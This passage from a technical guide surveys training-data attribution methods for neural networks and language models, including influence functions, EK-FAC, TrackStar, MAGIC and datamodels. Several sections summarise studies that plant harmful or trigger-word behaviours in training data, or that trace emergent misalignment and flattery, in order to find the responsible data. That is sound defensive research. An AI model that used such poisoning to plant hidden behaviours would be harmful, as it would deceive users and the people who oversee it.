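The estimates also poorly predict the effect of removing several values at once. Removing both the 3 and the 10 lowers the mean by 2.5, to 1.5, but the two estimates add up to only −1.25. Even the two exact leave-one-out effects add up to about −1.67.

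### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation works if training reached a true minimum and the Hessian is *positive-definite*, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction from that point. Both conditions hold for the mean but usually fail for neural networks.

Developers rarely train a network until the loss stops falling, partly because of the cost and partly because the network may start to fit accidental details of the training data. If training in the example starts from a prediction of 0 and stops after two steps of size 0.25, the prediction goes from 0 to 1 and then to 1.75. If the same two steps leave the 10 out of the loss but still divide the total by four, the prediction ends at about 0.68, so the true effect of removing the 10 from this unfinished model is about −1.07. The influence formula uses only the final weight, where the gradient for the 10 is $1.75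 - 10 = -8.25$, and gives about −2.06, nearly twice the true effect.

Inverting the Hessian is a separate problem. A large network can usually fit its data equally well with many different weights, so the loss is flat in some directions, and inverting the Hessian there amounts to dividing by zero. In other directions the loss may curve downwards, which can make the formula give the wrong sign.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual repair, which has two steps. The first replaces the Hessian with the *Gauss-Newton matrix*, which treats the network's outputs as if they changed in proportion to the weights and never has negative curvature. The second adds a small positive number, the *damping* $\lambda$, to the curvature in every direction. In the four-number example, damping of 0.5 would raise the curvature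 from 1 to 1.5 and shrink the estimate for the 10 from −1.5 to −1. The person who runs the calculation chooses the damping, so an assessor would need to know its value to interpret a score.

According to Grosse and colleagues, the repaired formula approximates the effect of changing an example's weight while also penalising any departure from the network's present weights and outputs. This differs from the leave-one-out effect, and they expect the more local calculation to miss large reorganisations during training. They checked their scores against this substitute quantity and left open how well it matches real training, so a score that is accurate by their test could still be wrong about the leave-one-out effect.

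### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

The main methods differ in what a developer has to save from training and in how much of the influence formula each method retains. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for attribution in large language models, groups methods in much the same way. Researchers also use text search as a baseline, although it does not measure influence.

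| Method | What the developer keeps | Calculation for each query | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search (BM25) | An index of the words in each passage | Count shared words, giving rare ones more weight | The passage uses the same words as the query |
| Gradient similarity | A compressed gradient for each training example | Compare the query's gradient with each stored one | A training step on the example would also improve the model on the query |
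| K-FAC and EK-FAC | Small curvature matrices for each layer, sometimes with compressed gradients | Correct the gradients for curvature, then compare them | Removing the example would raise the query loss, if the approximations hold |
| TrackStar | A compressed and corrected gradient for each example | Compare directions only | The example and the query push the weights in similar, distinctive directions |
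| Unrolling (SOURCE, MAGIC) | The training log and saved weights from along the run | Follow the example's effect through the later steps | Giving the example less weight in the training run would have raised the query loss |
| Datamodels | The results of many training runs on different subsets | Fit a formula that predicts the result from the subset | Models trained with the example tend to do better on the query |

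### Text search and gradient similarity

BM25, a standard search formula, ranks passages by how many of the query's words they contain. It doesn't use the trained model, so a passage would get the same score if the developer had left it out of training. The score therefore can't be evidence that a passage affected the model's behaviour, but it is a useful baseline for methods that need more computation. If ranking by gradients finds nothing that a word search would miss, the extra computation was probably wasted. The pedestrian detector's images contain no text, so a developer could search only their tags, like those that DataTrace collected in the runway-sign project.

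Gradient similarity is the influence formula without the Hessian. It also has a justification of its own, which comes from a method called TracIn. A training step on example $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To a first approximation, this reduces the query loss by

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z', \theta)^\top \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta).$$

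The sum of this amount over all training steps that used $z$ estimates what the example contributed. TracIn computes the sum from several saved versions of the weights. GradSim, the variant that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, needs less computation because it uses only the final version.

The full gradients are too large to store. For a model with 8 billion weights, the gradient of each training example contains 8 billion numbers. Developers therefore compress each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which shortens it while roughly preserving comparisons between gradients. They do this once per example and can reuse the result for every later query.

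Many implementations also scale every gradient to the same length, because examples with unusually large gradients would otherwise rank near the top for almost every query. The score then depends only on direction. In the four-number example, the scaled scores for 1, 2 and 3 would all be +1 and the score for 10 would be −1, so the scores would no longer show that the 10 matters six times as much as the 3. Large networks lose less information this way because their gradients can point in many directions, but a scaled score of 0.3 still does not correspond to any particular change in what the detector does.

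### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, far too many to store. K-FAC makes the calculation manageable by ignoring interactions between the network's layers and, within each layer, treating the incoming signals as independent of the gradients at the output.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Gauss-Newton matrix has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces the block with two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, one describing the inputs and one the output gradients, which together have two million entries. Under the two simplifications, a standard calculation on these small matrices gives the same result as inverting the large block. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which takes another pass through the training data.

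Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for a language model with 52 billion weights, but they used only some of the model's layers and searched a fraction of its training text. Liu and colleagues (2026) have since run K-FAC and EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion weights on four graphics processors, although their speed test scored only 512 training passages. Model size is now less of an obstacle than the size of the training set, because a developer has to compute at least one gradient for every training example.

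The developer still has to decide how to apply the curvature to those gradients. Grosse and colleagues simplify the query gradients and go through the training data again for each batch of queries. Others correct and compress each training gradient once and store the result. Sindlinger and colleagues compared the rankings from these methods on only 16 query pairs for each of several grammatical phenomena. Two ways of storing compressed gradients agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. The batch method's correlations with the others were lower, at 0.20 to 0.75. An assessor who reads only "EK-FAC" in a report would therefore know little about the order of the results.

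TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, approximates the curvature more cheaply. It corrects each gradient in four stages:

1. Divide each entry by its typical size during training, which the training software has already estimated, so that a few weights with large gradients do not dominate.
2. Compress the gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random matrix.
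3. Reduce the directions that are common to many examples, using a table of how the compressed gradients vary together.
4. Scale the result to unit length.

The score is the similarity in direction between two corrected gradients. Chang and colleagues scored all 365 million passages in the training text of a model with 8 billion weights. At four bytes per number, the compressed gradients take up about 96 terabytes, while the full ones would take up nearly 12 million terabytes.

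In stage 3, they combine the variation among training passages with the variation among the queries, and give the queries most of the weight. Without this, passages that merely resembled the wording of the question template kept appearing near the top. The method has a drawback for audits, because the score linking a passage to one query depends on which other queries the developer included. A developer who adds fifty queries may get a different ranking for the old ones, even though the model and the data haven't changed. An assessor would need the full list of queries to reproduce even one score. Sindlinger and colleagues followed another software library in leaving out stage 1, so two projects can both report TrackStar scores that they calculated differently.

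### Following the training run

Unrolling methods avoid the assumption of a finished minimum by following the training steps that actually took place. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, start from the effect of leaving an example out of a single step $k$ and estimate the resulting change in the query loss as

$$\eta_k\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z', \theta_T)^\top\, M_{T-1}\, M_{T-2} \cdots M_{k+1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta_k), \qquad M_t = I - \eta_t H_t.$$

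Here $T$ is the number of steps, $\eta_t$ the step size at step $t$, and $H_t$ the Hessian at that step. Multiplying a parameter change by the identity matrix $I$ leaves it unaltered, so each factor $M_t$ determines how much of the original change a later step preserves.

In the two-step run on 1, 2, 3 and 10, the prediction at the first step is 0 and the gradient for the 10 is −10. Removing the 10 at this step changes the prediction by $0.25 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-10) = -0.625$, which the second step multiplies by $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, leaving about −0.47. At the second step, the prediction is 1 and the gradient is −9, which adds about −0.56. The total is −1.03, close to the true −1.07, while the ordinary influence formula gave −2.06. The small remaining error comes from using a linear approximation around the original run.

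Unrolling the training of a large network exactly requires storing or reconstructing its weights at every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) therefore introduced SOURCE as a compromise between unrolling and influence functions. As *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains, SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as statistically steady within each. This is a much weaker assumption than that training has reached a minimum, but it could fail if the network changes abruptly within a segment.

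MAGIC computes the derivative through the whole training run exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom give every training example an adjustable weight, normally 1, and calculate how the query result would respond to a tiny change in each one. They use the REPLAY algorithm, which works backwards from the end of training. As *GUILD* (2026) describes, REPLAY saves some versions of the model's weights and re-runs the training steps between them when it needs the others. The developer therefore has to keep the complete learning configuration, including the order of the examples. A good lineage record contains these items, so unrolling uses it as an input to the attribution.

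One such calculation covers every possible removal of training data for a single query. To predict the effect of leaving out 50 images, the developer adds up 50 numbers. Each additional query requires another pass backwards through training, so the computation grows with the number of queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a way to compress many queries into fewer calculations.

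Ilyas and Engstrom also separate two questions that other methods tend to mix. The first is how newly trained models would behave on average if the data changed, and the second is how one specific model would have behaved. When training involves chance, attribution can answer only the first. To ask the second, they fix the starting weights and the data order. An assessor would usually want the answer for the specific model, because a car or aircraft carries one particular set of weights. A developer deciding whether to delete some images and train again may care more about the average.

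MAGIC also requires *smooth* training, in which doubling a small change to an example's weight roughly doubles its effect, so a simple prediction can work. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom found that no simple method can predict the effect well for those procedures. Developers can often build a smooth version of a procedure, but they would have to use it from the start. A company that has already trained its detector in the ordinary way would need to train another and then justify putting the new one in the car.

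The formula must also match the training software. Deng and colleagues point out that most unrolling methods assume the simple update rule from the background section, while developers of modern networks mostly use AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients, so an example can affect later steps through those averages as well as through the weights. They derived a version for AdamW and found that the mismatch had been a major source of error.

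### Fitting many trained models

A *datamodel* is a simple formula that predicts a model's result on a query from the list of the model's training examples. To fit the formula, the developer trains many models on different subsets of the data and records each model's result on the query. The method uses no gradients.

The four numbers have six possible pairs. Training a model on each pair gives the following predictions.

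| Training pair | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 10 | 5.5 |
| 2 and 10 | 6 |
| 3 and 10 | 6.5 |

The average prediction is 6 when the 10 is included and 2 when it is not, so including the 10 adds 4. In the full set of four, it adds only 2. Both figures are correct. They differ because the datamodel describes models trained on half the data, where each example has more influence.

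The links are based on models that were actually trained, which makes them easier to defend than links based on a chain of approximations. But those models are not the delivered model. The method also requires too much computation as models grow, and Chang and colleagues rule it out for the main training of a language model. For a small detector such as the runway-sign reader, with its 500 simulated images, hundreds of training runs may be practical.

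### From a ranking to a link

A link in a requirements trace is either present or absent, whereas attribution gives every training example a number for every query. For the missed bicycle, 10,000 images produce 10,000 numbers. Most methods give these numbers a sign, because some images made the detector more likely to detect the person and others made it less likely. To get a list of links, one has to decide how to treat the sign and where to cut off the ranking.

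Certified traces have no link that means "works against". A developer investigating the missed bicycle would mainly want the images that made the detector worse, while one showing that the data support a requirement would want those that made it better. Both need to know whether a positive score marks a helpful or a harmful image. Sindlinger and colleagues use positive scores for helpful examples, but note that Koh and Liang's original formula has the opposite sign. Some methods discard the sign. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, adjust the model towards and away from its own output, and rank training passages by how much their loss differs between the two adjusted models. Because they take the absolute difference, a passage that encouraged the output can get the same score as one that discouraged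 it.

The scores seldom have an obvious cutoff. Grosse and colleagues found that the largest scores roughly followed a power law. A few passages had much more influence than the rest, but the total influence was spread over many passages. As an invented example, suppose all 10,000 images have positive scores that fall in proportion to $1/r$, where $r$ is the image's rank.

| Highest-ranked images counted as links | Share of the total score |
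|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 53% |
| About 3,760 | 90% |

A reviewer can look at ten images, but a record limited to those ten would omit 70% of the influence. A record covering 90% would link more than a third of the dataset to one missed pedestrian, which is little better than linking every urban image to the requirement "urban".

Another disadvantage of taking a fixed number of top-ranked examples is that every behaviour would get ten links, however weak, so the record could never contain an empty row. Engineers use empty rows in a requirements trace to find forgotten requirements and unrequested code. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, could set a sensible number for each query because they had written the training documents and knew how many taught each invented fact. A developer tracing an unexpected failure does not know how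 many training examples contributed to it.

A minimum score allows empty rows, provided that the score has a meaningful unit. For MAGIC or an unscaled influence function, the developer could record a link whenever removing an image would change the query loss by at least 0.01. For TrackStar, the minimum would be a similarity in direction, and it would be hard to justify a cutoff of 0.2 over one of 0.19. With either kind of score, a thousand images just below the minimum could together have more effect than the few that reach it.

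A third rule would link the behaviour to a set of images whose joint removal would change the detector's output from "no person" to "person". This is closest to what an assessor would understand by a cause, and retraining without those images would test it. The rule requires a method that can predict the effect of removing a group, and several groups might qualify. Whichever rule the developer chooses, the assessor should insist on seeing it before the scores are computed, since a developer who has seen the ranking could set the cutoff to exclude an embarrassing image.

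An estimate can rank the examples correctly and still give the wrong links under such a rule. Suppose the model trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10 must predict less than 2.25. Removing the 10 lowers the prediction to 2, so the record should list the 10 alone as the cause of the violation. The influence function estimates a prediction of 2.5 without the 10, so a developer relying on that estimate would conclude that removing the 10 wasn't enough.

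## Choosing the training unit and the behaviour to link

A cutoff determines which scores count as links, but the developer also has to choose which training units and behaviours to link. The training unit could be a word, an image, a whole dataset or a period of training. The behaviour could be one missed pedestrian or a general tendency to miss people. Engineers who write low-level requirements under DO-178C face a similar choice, and they can test each requirement by asking whether a programmer could write the code from it alone. Developers of trained models have no agreed test like this for choosing units and behaviours.

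| Training unit | What a reviewer can do with a link to it | What the link leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Token (a word or part of a word) | Correct a wrong word or number | The sentence that gives the word its meaning |
| Passage | Read it and judge whether it supports the behaviour | Where the text came from, unless the provenance record shows this |
| Document or image | Keep it, relabel it or remove it | Which part mattered, and whether near-copies had the same effect |
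| Dataset or source | Question the supplier, or stop using the source | Which items mattered |
| Stage of training | Change what the model learns at that point | Which of the items at that stage mattered |

### Tokens, passages and documents

The gradient for a training document is the sum of contributions from its tokens, so a developer can split the document's score into token scores. Liu and colleagues do this for gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC, but they do not claim that it works for every method in their library.

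Yu and colleagues used token scores to find out why document scores fail. They taught a small language model invented facts, such as that a function always returns the same value, and asked about each fact in wording that appeared in no training document. A good method should rank the documents that state the fact above all others. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, EK-FAC's recall (the share of the right documents that it found) fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The evidence was in only a few of the documents' tokens, and the ordinary document score averages these with all the rest.

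The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient is $(1-p)$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the trained model gives the token that states the fact a probability of 0.99, that token contributes only a hundredth of what it would under the log-odds loss. The tokens from which the model learned its most confident predictions can therefore get the lowest scores.

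Yu and colleagues changed the loss and tried averaging the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one of their harder tests, which used gradient similarity and added documents that imitated the wording of the questions, recall changed as follows.

| Loss for the scores | All tokens | Ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

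The model was trained with the ordinary loss, so a score based on log-odds no longer estimates the effect of removing a document as the influence formula does. The log-odds score still did better when Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents from a separate collection of factual statements and retrained. With EK-FAC, using the log-odds loss and choosing the top ten tokens increased the drop in factual accuracy from 30% to 46% when they removed the most documents. Most of the increase came from the new loss, because choosing the top ten tokens changed the drop by at most six points.

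A token link can let a reviewer correct one wrong word in a training sentence and keep the rest. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted 100 examples with factual errors, such as Na as the symbol for silver, among 900 clean ones. When the model later gave Na as the element with atomic number 47, their token scores picked out "Na" in a training sentence about a Roman coin.

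But a token's score does not measure the effect of deleting that token, because the network's internal values at each position already depend on the words before it, as Yu and colleagues point out. Some behaviour also can't be traced to single tokens. When Berdoz and colleagues traced a writing style, the highlighted tokens pointed to first-person narration, which is visible only in a longer stretch of text. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) builds token-level traces into the model itself, but leaves open whether they combine into sensible links for a whole sequence or document.

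For most purposes, then, a reviewer needs at least the passage to explain why the text belongs in the training data, and can use the token scores as a guide to where to look. The document also matters because it has an author, a publisher and perhaps a licence, and people normally make decisions about these for the whole document.

### Sources and stages of training

Developers can score a source by adding up the scores of its individual items. *Traceprop* (2026) does this for tables of records such as loan applications, and compares the result with a baseline that doesn't use the training records' scores. The source scores were 4 to 16 percentage points more accurate than the baseline on three datasets that each combined data from several real sources. On the fourth, a single survey-style table that the researchers had divided into parts, the source scores were about 2 points less accurate.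 One comparison of four datasets can't establish why, but it suggests that a source is a sensible unit only if the division exists outside the analysis, for instance because different suppliers collected the data.

The unit can also be a category. *GRASP* (2026) averages scores by the topic and format of web pages. When the target was a model's performance on science questions, knowledge-dense pages got positive scores, while notices and FAQs got negative ones. An engineer could average scores the same way over the parts of a domain coverage model, which reviewers already understand.

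None of these units shows when the data had its effect, and the same item can help early in training and do harm later. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the features of animals and plants. It learned to separate animals from plants before it learned to separate mammals from birds. The example "dog" helped the network with "sparrow" during the earlier stage, because both are animals, and hurt it during the later one. When Lee and colleagues removed an example for only a short period of training, the loss changed most if their influence score peaked in that period. They saw similar shifts of influence in language models, but ran the removal test on the small network.

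A link that covers all of training may therefore combine a helpful effect and a harmful one. But the stage alone is a poor unit, as Nautiyal (2026) found for reinforcement learning in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, called *rollouts*, and the training software rewards the better ones. Nautiyal taught a model to respond to one nonsense word with another by giving extra reward to some early rollouts, then tried to find those rollouts with attribution methods.

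The methods did four to five times better than chance, but so did ranking by gradient size alone, which contains no information about the behaviour. All the rollouts in a training step shared one gradient, so the scores could only identify which steps had changed the model. Within those steps, no method did noticeably better than picking rollouts at random. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the rewarded rollouts weakened the behaviour, and the share of test prompts that triggered it fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three random seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. The rewarded rollouts were the cause, and a person could describe them in one sentence, but the available scores could not pick them out.

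### Duplicates and groups

The mean example shows why a group can have an effect that its members' scores conceal. Suppose the training data contain a second 10.

| Removed from 1, 2, 3, 10, 10 | Prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2 | |
| One 10 | 4 | −1.2 |
| Both 10s | 2 | −3.2 |

The two single effects add up to −2.4, only three quarters of the joint effect. If a requirement limits the prediction to 3.5, the model still violates it after either 10 is removed alone. A record of single removals would therefore list no cause for the violation, although the two 10s together caused it.

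The error goes the other way when a developer adds data. Starting from 1, 2 and 3, adding one 10 raises the prediction from 2 to 4, and adding a second raises it only to 5.2. Doubling the effect of the first addition gives an estimated rise of 4, but the actual rise is 3.2. Estimating the combined effect of duplicates from the effect of one therefore understates it for removal and overstates it for addition.

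Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this in a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They combined 1,000 unique question-and-answer records with 100 records that each had five versions, differing in a single token of the answer, and trained 1,000 models on random halves of the data. Leaving out a unique record raised the loss on that record by 1.41 on average. For a record with near-copies, the average rise was only 0.50, because 15 out of 16 models had at least one of the other four versions in their training data. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-copies about five times better, on a standard measure of text similarity. Leave-one-out effects would therefore have shown the weakest links for the answers that the models had memorised best.

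Near-copies of a record narrow the gap between its two highest influence scores. The highest score was on average 9.1 times the second highest for a unique record, but only 1.3 times for a record with near-copies. Meeus and colleagues found naturally occurring near-duplicates in a public image collection by looking for this smaller gap. The check requires many trained models, but a developer could also search for near-copies directly before computing any scores.

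Estimates of group effects need more than addition. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for the interaction between examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\, u_S.$$

Here $f$ is the behaviour expressed as a number, $u_S$ is the sum of the curvature-corrected gradients of the group's members, and $H_f$ describes how $f$ curves as the weights change. The term on the left is the ordinary sum of influence scores. Heo and colleagues tested the formula by retraining without each of several groups of similar examples, in six combinations of dataset and small model. The ordinary sum ranked the groups well in some cases and almost at random in others. The added term improved the rank correlation with the retraining results by up to 0.67.

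The correction would not help with the two 10s. The behaviour there is the prediction, which is the weight itself, so $H_f$ and the added term are both zero. The estimated effect is −0.96 for each 10 and −1.92 for both, while the true effect of both is −3.2. This error comes from the estimated movement of the weights, which Heo and colleagues leave unchanged. They tested a published correction to that movement but found it unstable in neural networks.

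A group can also be too large or too mixed. In the same five numbers, removing the 1 raises the prediction by 1.05 and removing one 10 lowers it by 1.2, but removing both lowers it by only 0.2. If the 1 and the 10 were grouped in one unit, that unit would seem hardly to matter. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) measure how much the effects of a group's members vary. They found that the ordinary estimate tends to be less accurate for groups with more variation, although they judged accuracy against a substitute quantity like that of Grosse and colleagues rather than by retraining. They also split a group into clusters whose contributions add up to the group's original score. A record could show the variation next to each group's score, so that a reviewer could tell a unit that has no effect from one whose parts cancel out.

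The unit has to be a group when the remaining data contain other items that teach the same thing, or when many items each have an effect too small to detect. Its members should be in the dataset for the same reason and push the behaviour in the same direction. Taking the ten highest-scoring items is not a good way to form such a group. When Heo and colleagues used ordinary influence scores to choose small training sets for image classifiers, the chosen images came from only a few classes, and the resulting models did worse than models trained on random images.

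### One output, a fact or a class of outputs

A single output is the easiest behaviour to measure, and it suits an investigator who wants to know why the detector missed one person. But an output used as the query contains much besides the behaviour of interest. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. These links may be correct for that exact text, but they explain little about why the model encouraged violence.

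Li and colleagues also start from single bad outputs, but they compare the model's internal state rather than gradients for all its weights. For each training example and each query, their method, RepT, takes two things from one layer of the network:

1. the internal values at the last token of the prompt, which summarise what the model has read;
2. the gradient at the first token of the response, which shows how those values would have to change to produce it.

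It joins them into one vector and ranks training examples by how closely their vectors point in the query's direction. In one test on three models, Li and colleagues planted 250 harmful examples among 4,750 ordinary ones. Between 98 and 100 of the 100 highest-ranked examples were harmful, compared with 43 to 56 for the best competing method, 6 to 23 for influence functions, and 5 expected by chance.

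These figures show that RepT identifies the planted examples. Li and colleagues did not remove the high-ranking examples and retrain, so they have not shown that those examples caused the output, although they describe the results as causal. This may matter little in their setting, because only the planted data could plausibly have taught the behaviour. In a dataset with many harmless texts on the same subject, similar vectors would be weaker evidence of causation.

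A fact is broader than an output, because the model should give the same answer however the question is worded. A developer would need to test the fact with several questions, preferably in words that the training documents don't use. Yu and colleagues did this, though only for answers one token long. A class of outputs is broader still. For the detector, the behaviour could be the average loss on 200 images of people pushing bicycles. A class is closest to how engineers write requirements, and its average depends less on the details of any one photograph. The average has the same weakness as a mixed group of training data, because a training image that helps the detector by day and hurts it at dusk may get a score near zero. The class should therefore be narrow enough that its members fail for the same reason.

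### Dispositions and concepts

A *disposition* is a general tendency, such as flattering the user, which no list of outputs fully captures. Kowal and colleagues replace the query loss with a measure of a concept inside the network. They start with a direction $v$ among the internal values of one layer that engineers have found to go with the trait. The amount of the concept in the network's response to an input $x'$ is

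$$f_v(x', \theta) = v^\top a(x', \theta),$$

where $a$ stands for the layer's internal values. Concept Influence uses the gradient of this amount where the influence formula has the query gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta f_v(x', \theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

The input still affects the score, but only through the way the internal values at that layer depend on the weights.

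Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on two language models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They used four training sets, each half ordinary examples and half flawed ones. The flawed halves contained strange opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. Training on such narrow flawed data can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, trained again and had another language model rate the retrained model from 0 to 100 for traits such as "evil". Concept Influence separated the harmful examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four sets. For insecure code, training on the full set gave an evil score of about 1, and training on a small subset of the highest-ranked examples gave roughly ten times that.

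Scoring 1,000 examples with the new measure took 1,170 seconds, against 1,161 for ordinary influence functions, and neither figure includes preparing the curvature. Kowal and colleagues derive faster approximations from the measure. The simplest, the vector filter, took 57 seconds. It checks how strongly each training example activates the concept but ignores what training does to the weights, and it sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics, whose text has little to do with evil.

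The vector filter did best on real conversations. Kowal and colleagues trained a model on OASST1, a public collection of conversations with an assistant. The model's score for following instructions rose from 38 to 67, and its evil score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3. When trained on only the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest, the model also reached 67, with an evil score of 0.8. These evil scores are all very low on a 100-point scale, so the experiment is better evidence of how little data the model needed than of the filter's ability to remove a serious disposition.

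An assessor must also check the direction $v$. If it partly measures angry language instead of harmful intent, the record will link the requirement to the wrong training data even if the calculations are correct. The developer would have to show that the internal measure rises and falls with the behaviour in the requirement, including in situations not used to find the direction.

Some dispositions may not have a small set of causes. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues in which the tendency to flatter was spread throughout the human preference data, so filtering it out would have meant removing much of that data.

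### A test for the size of a unit

DO-178C's test for low-level requirements limits only how coarse they can be. A requirement fails if the programmer has to guess what to implement, but one that restates every line of code would pass. Units of training data also need a minimum size, because a single token or image usually has no detectable effect. A comparable test would require each unit to be small enough for a reviewer to say why it is there, and large enough that removing it measurably changes the behaviour.

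The part about the reviewer excludes "all urban images", and also any group whose only common feature is a high score. A set of roundabout pictures from one camera would pass, and so would all the near-copies of one article. To apply the other part, the developer has to know how much the behaviour varies when nothing in the data changes. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between training runs with different seeds, and the developer trains $m$ models with the unit and $m$ without it, the average change should exceed roughly

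$$2\sigma\sqrt{2/m}.$$

In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings produced the planted behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts, a standard deviation of 0.3. Three runs of each kind would therefore reveal only a change of about 0.5 or more, which is larger than any drop in the earlier retraining test. Nautiyal could detect those drops by comparing runs with the same seed and also removing random rollouts as a check. With independent runs, detecting an average drop of 0.27 would take about ten runs of each kind.

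A developer could begin with the smallest items that a reviewer can explain, and merge those with the same explanation until removing them has a measurable effect. For the missed bicycle, one picture of a cyclist labelled as background would probably have no effect, but all the pictures with that mistake might together account for the failure. If only a group of unrelated items has a measurable effect, no unit passes the test. The record should then list the behaviour as having no traceable cause in the data, as would probably happen with the tendency to flatter.

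## Checking that the links are complete

A record can be incomplete in two ways even if every link in it is correct. *Forward completeness* means that every behaviour that matters is linked to the data that explain it. *Backward completeness* means that every item of training data has either a known effect on the model or a documented reason to be in the dataset. In a requirements trace, the corresponding gaps are a requirement with no code and code with no requirement.

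### How far the links reach

Most attribution methods start from a behaviour and rank the data, so they record links in the forward direction only. Suppose the developer of a language model lists 1,000 behaviours and links ten training documents to each. These links reach at most 10,000 documents, or 0.1% of a corpus of ten million, and probably fewer, since some documents would appear under several behaviours. To reach every document, the developer would need a million behaviours, even if no two shared a document.

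The developer can account for the other 99.9% of the documents by explaining why they were included instead of how they affected the model. One entry in a domain coverage model, or one decision to include a source, can justify thousands of documents. Reviewers can check that justification without any attribution, but it doesn't show what the model learned from the documents.

Forward completeness also needs a test, because linking ten documents to a behaviour doesn't show that they fully explain it. One test is to remove the linked documents, retrain the model and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If most of it remains, the explanation was incomplete, even if every removed document contributed something.

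### Removing the evidence for a known ability

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a test of this kind on abilities whose sources they could find in advance. They chose four grammatical patterns and a benchmark of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained small GPT-2-type language models, with 125 or 356 million weights, on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Then they deleted the sentences that contained a pattern or supported the facts, and trained a second model on the remaining text from the same starting weights.

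To test grammar, they gave both models pairs of sentences, one correct and one wrong, and checked which got the higher probability. For a fact, the model had to rank the right answer first in three different wordings. They tested only facts whose two names occurred together in at least ten training sentences. That left 601 facts for their main corpus, the freely licensed Common Corpus, and 3,221 for Wikipedia.

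The table gives the results for the largest model trained on each corpus. The last column shows, for the best influence method in each row, how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property in question.

| Ability | Correct with all the data | Lost after the deletion | Share lost | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 981 of 1,000 | 69 | 7% | 86% |
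| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86 of 100 | 33 | 38% | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 587 of 1,000 | 191 | 33% | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 750 of 1,000 | 354 | 47% | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 113 of 601 | 52 | 46% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 659 of 3,221 | 261 | 40% | 26% |

In every row, more than half of the correct answers stayed correct after the deletion. The Common Corpus model still got 61 of its 113 facts right, even though every sentence that the filter recognised as naming both halves of one of those facts had been removed from its training text.

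Overall accuracy on the supported facts fell by only 3.7 points on Common Corpus and 3.2 on Wikipedia. These figures understate the effect, because the first models already had most of the facts wrong and the second models gained 30 and 158 facts that the first had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues think the gains come from competition between answers. For example, with the sentences about Warsaw removed, Warsaw is no longer a plausible capital for the Czech Republic, so the model answers Prague. If they are right, documents about Warsaw had been affecting an answer that nobody would have thought to link to them. The gains also suggest that some of the 52 losses may have had little to do with the missing evidence, but one model of each kind is not enough to tell how many.

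The last column covers only the abilities that disappeared after the deletion, because retraining showed that the deleted sentences mattered only for those abilities. The influence methods were therefore tested on the easiest cases. The experiment can't identify the right sentences for the 61 surviving facts, so nobody can score a method on them.

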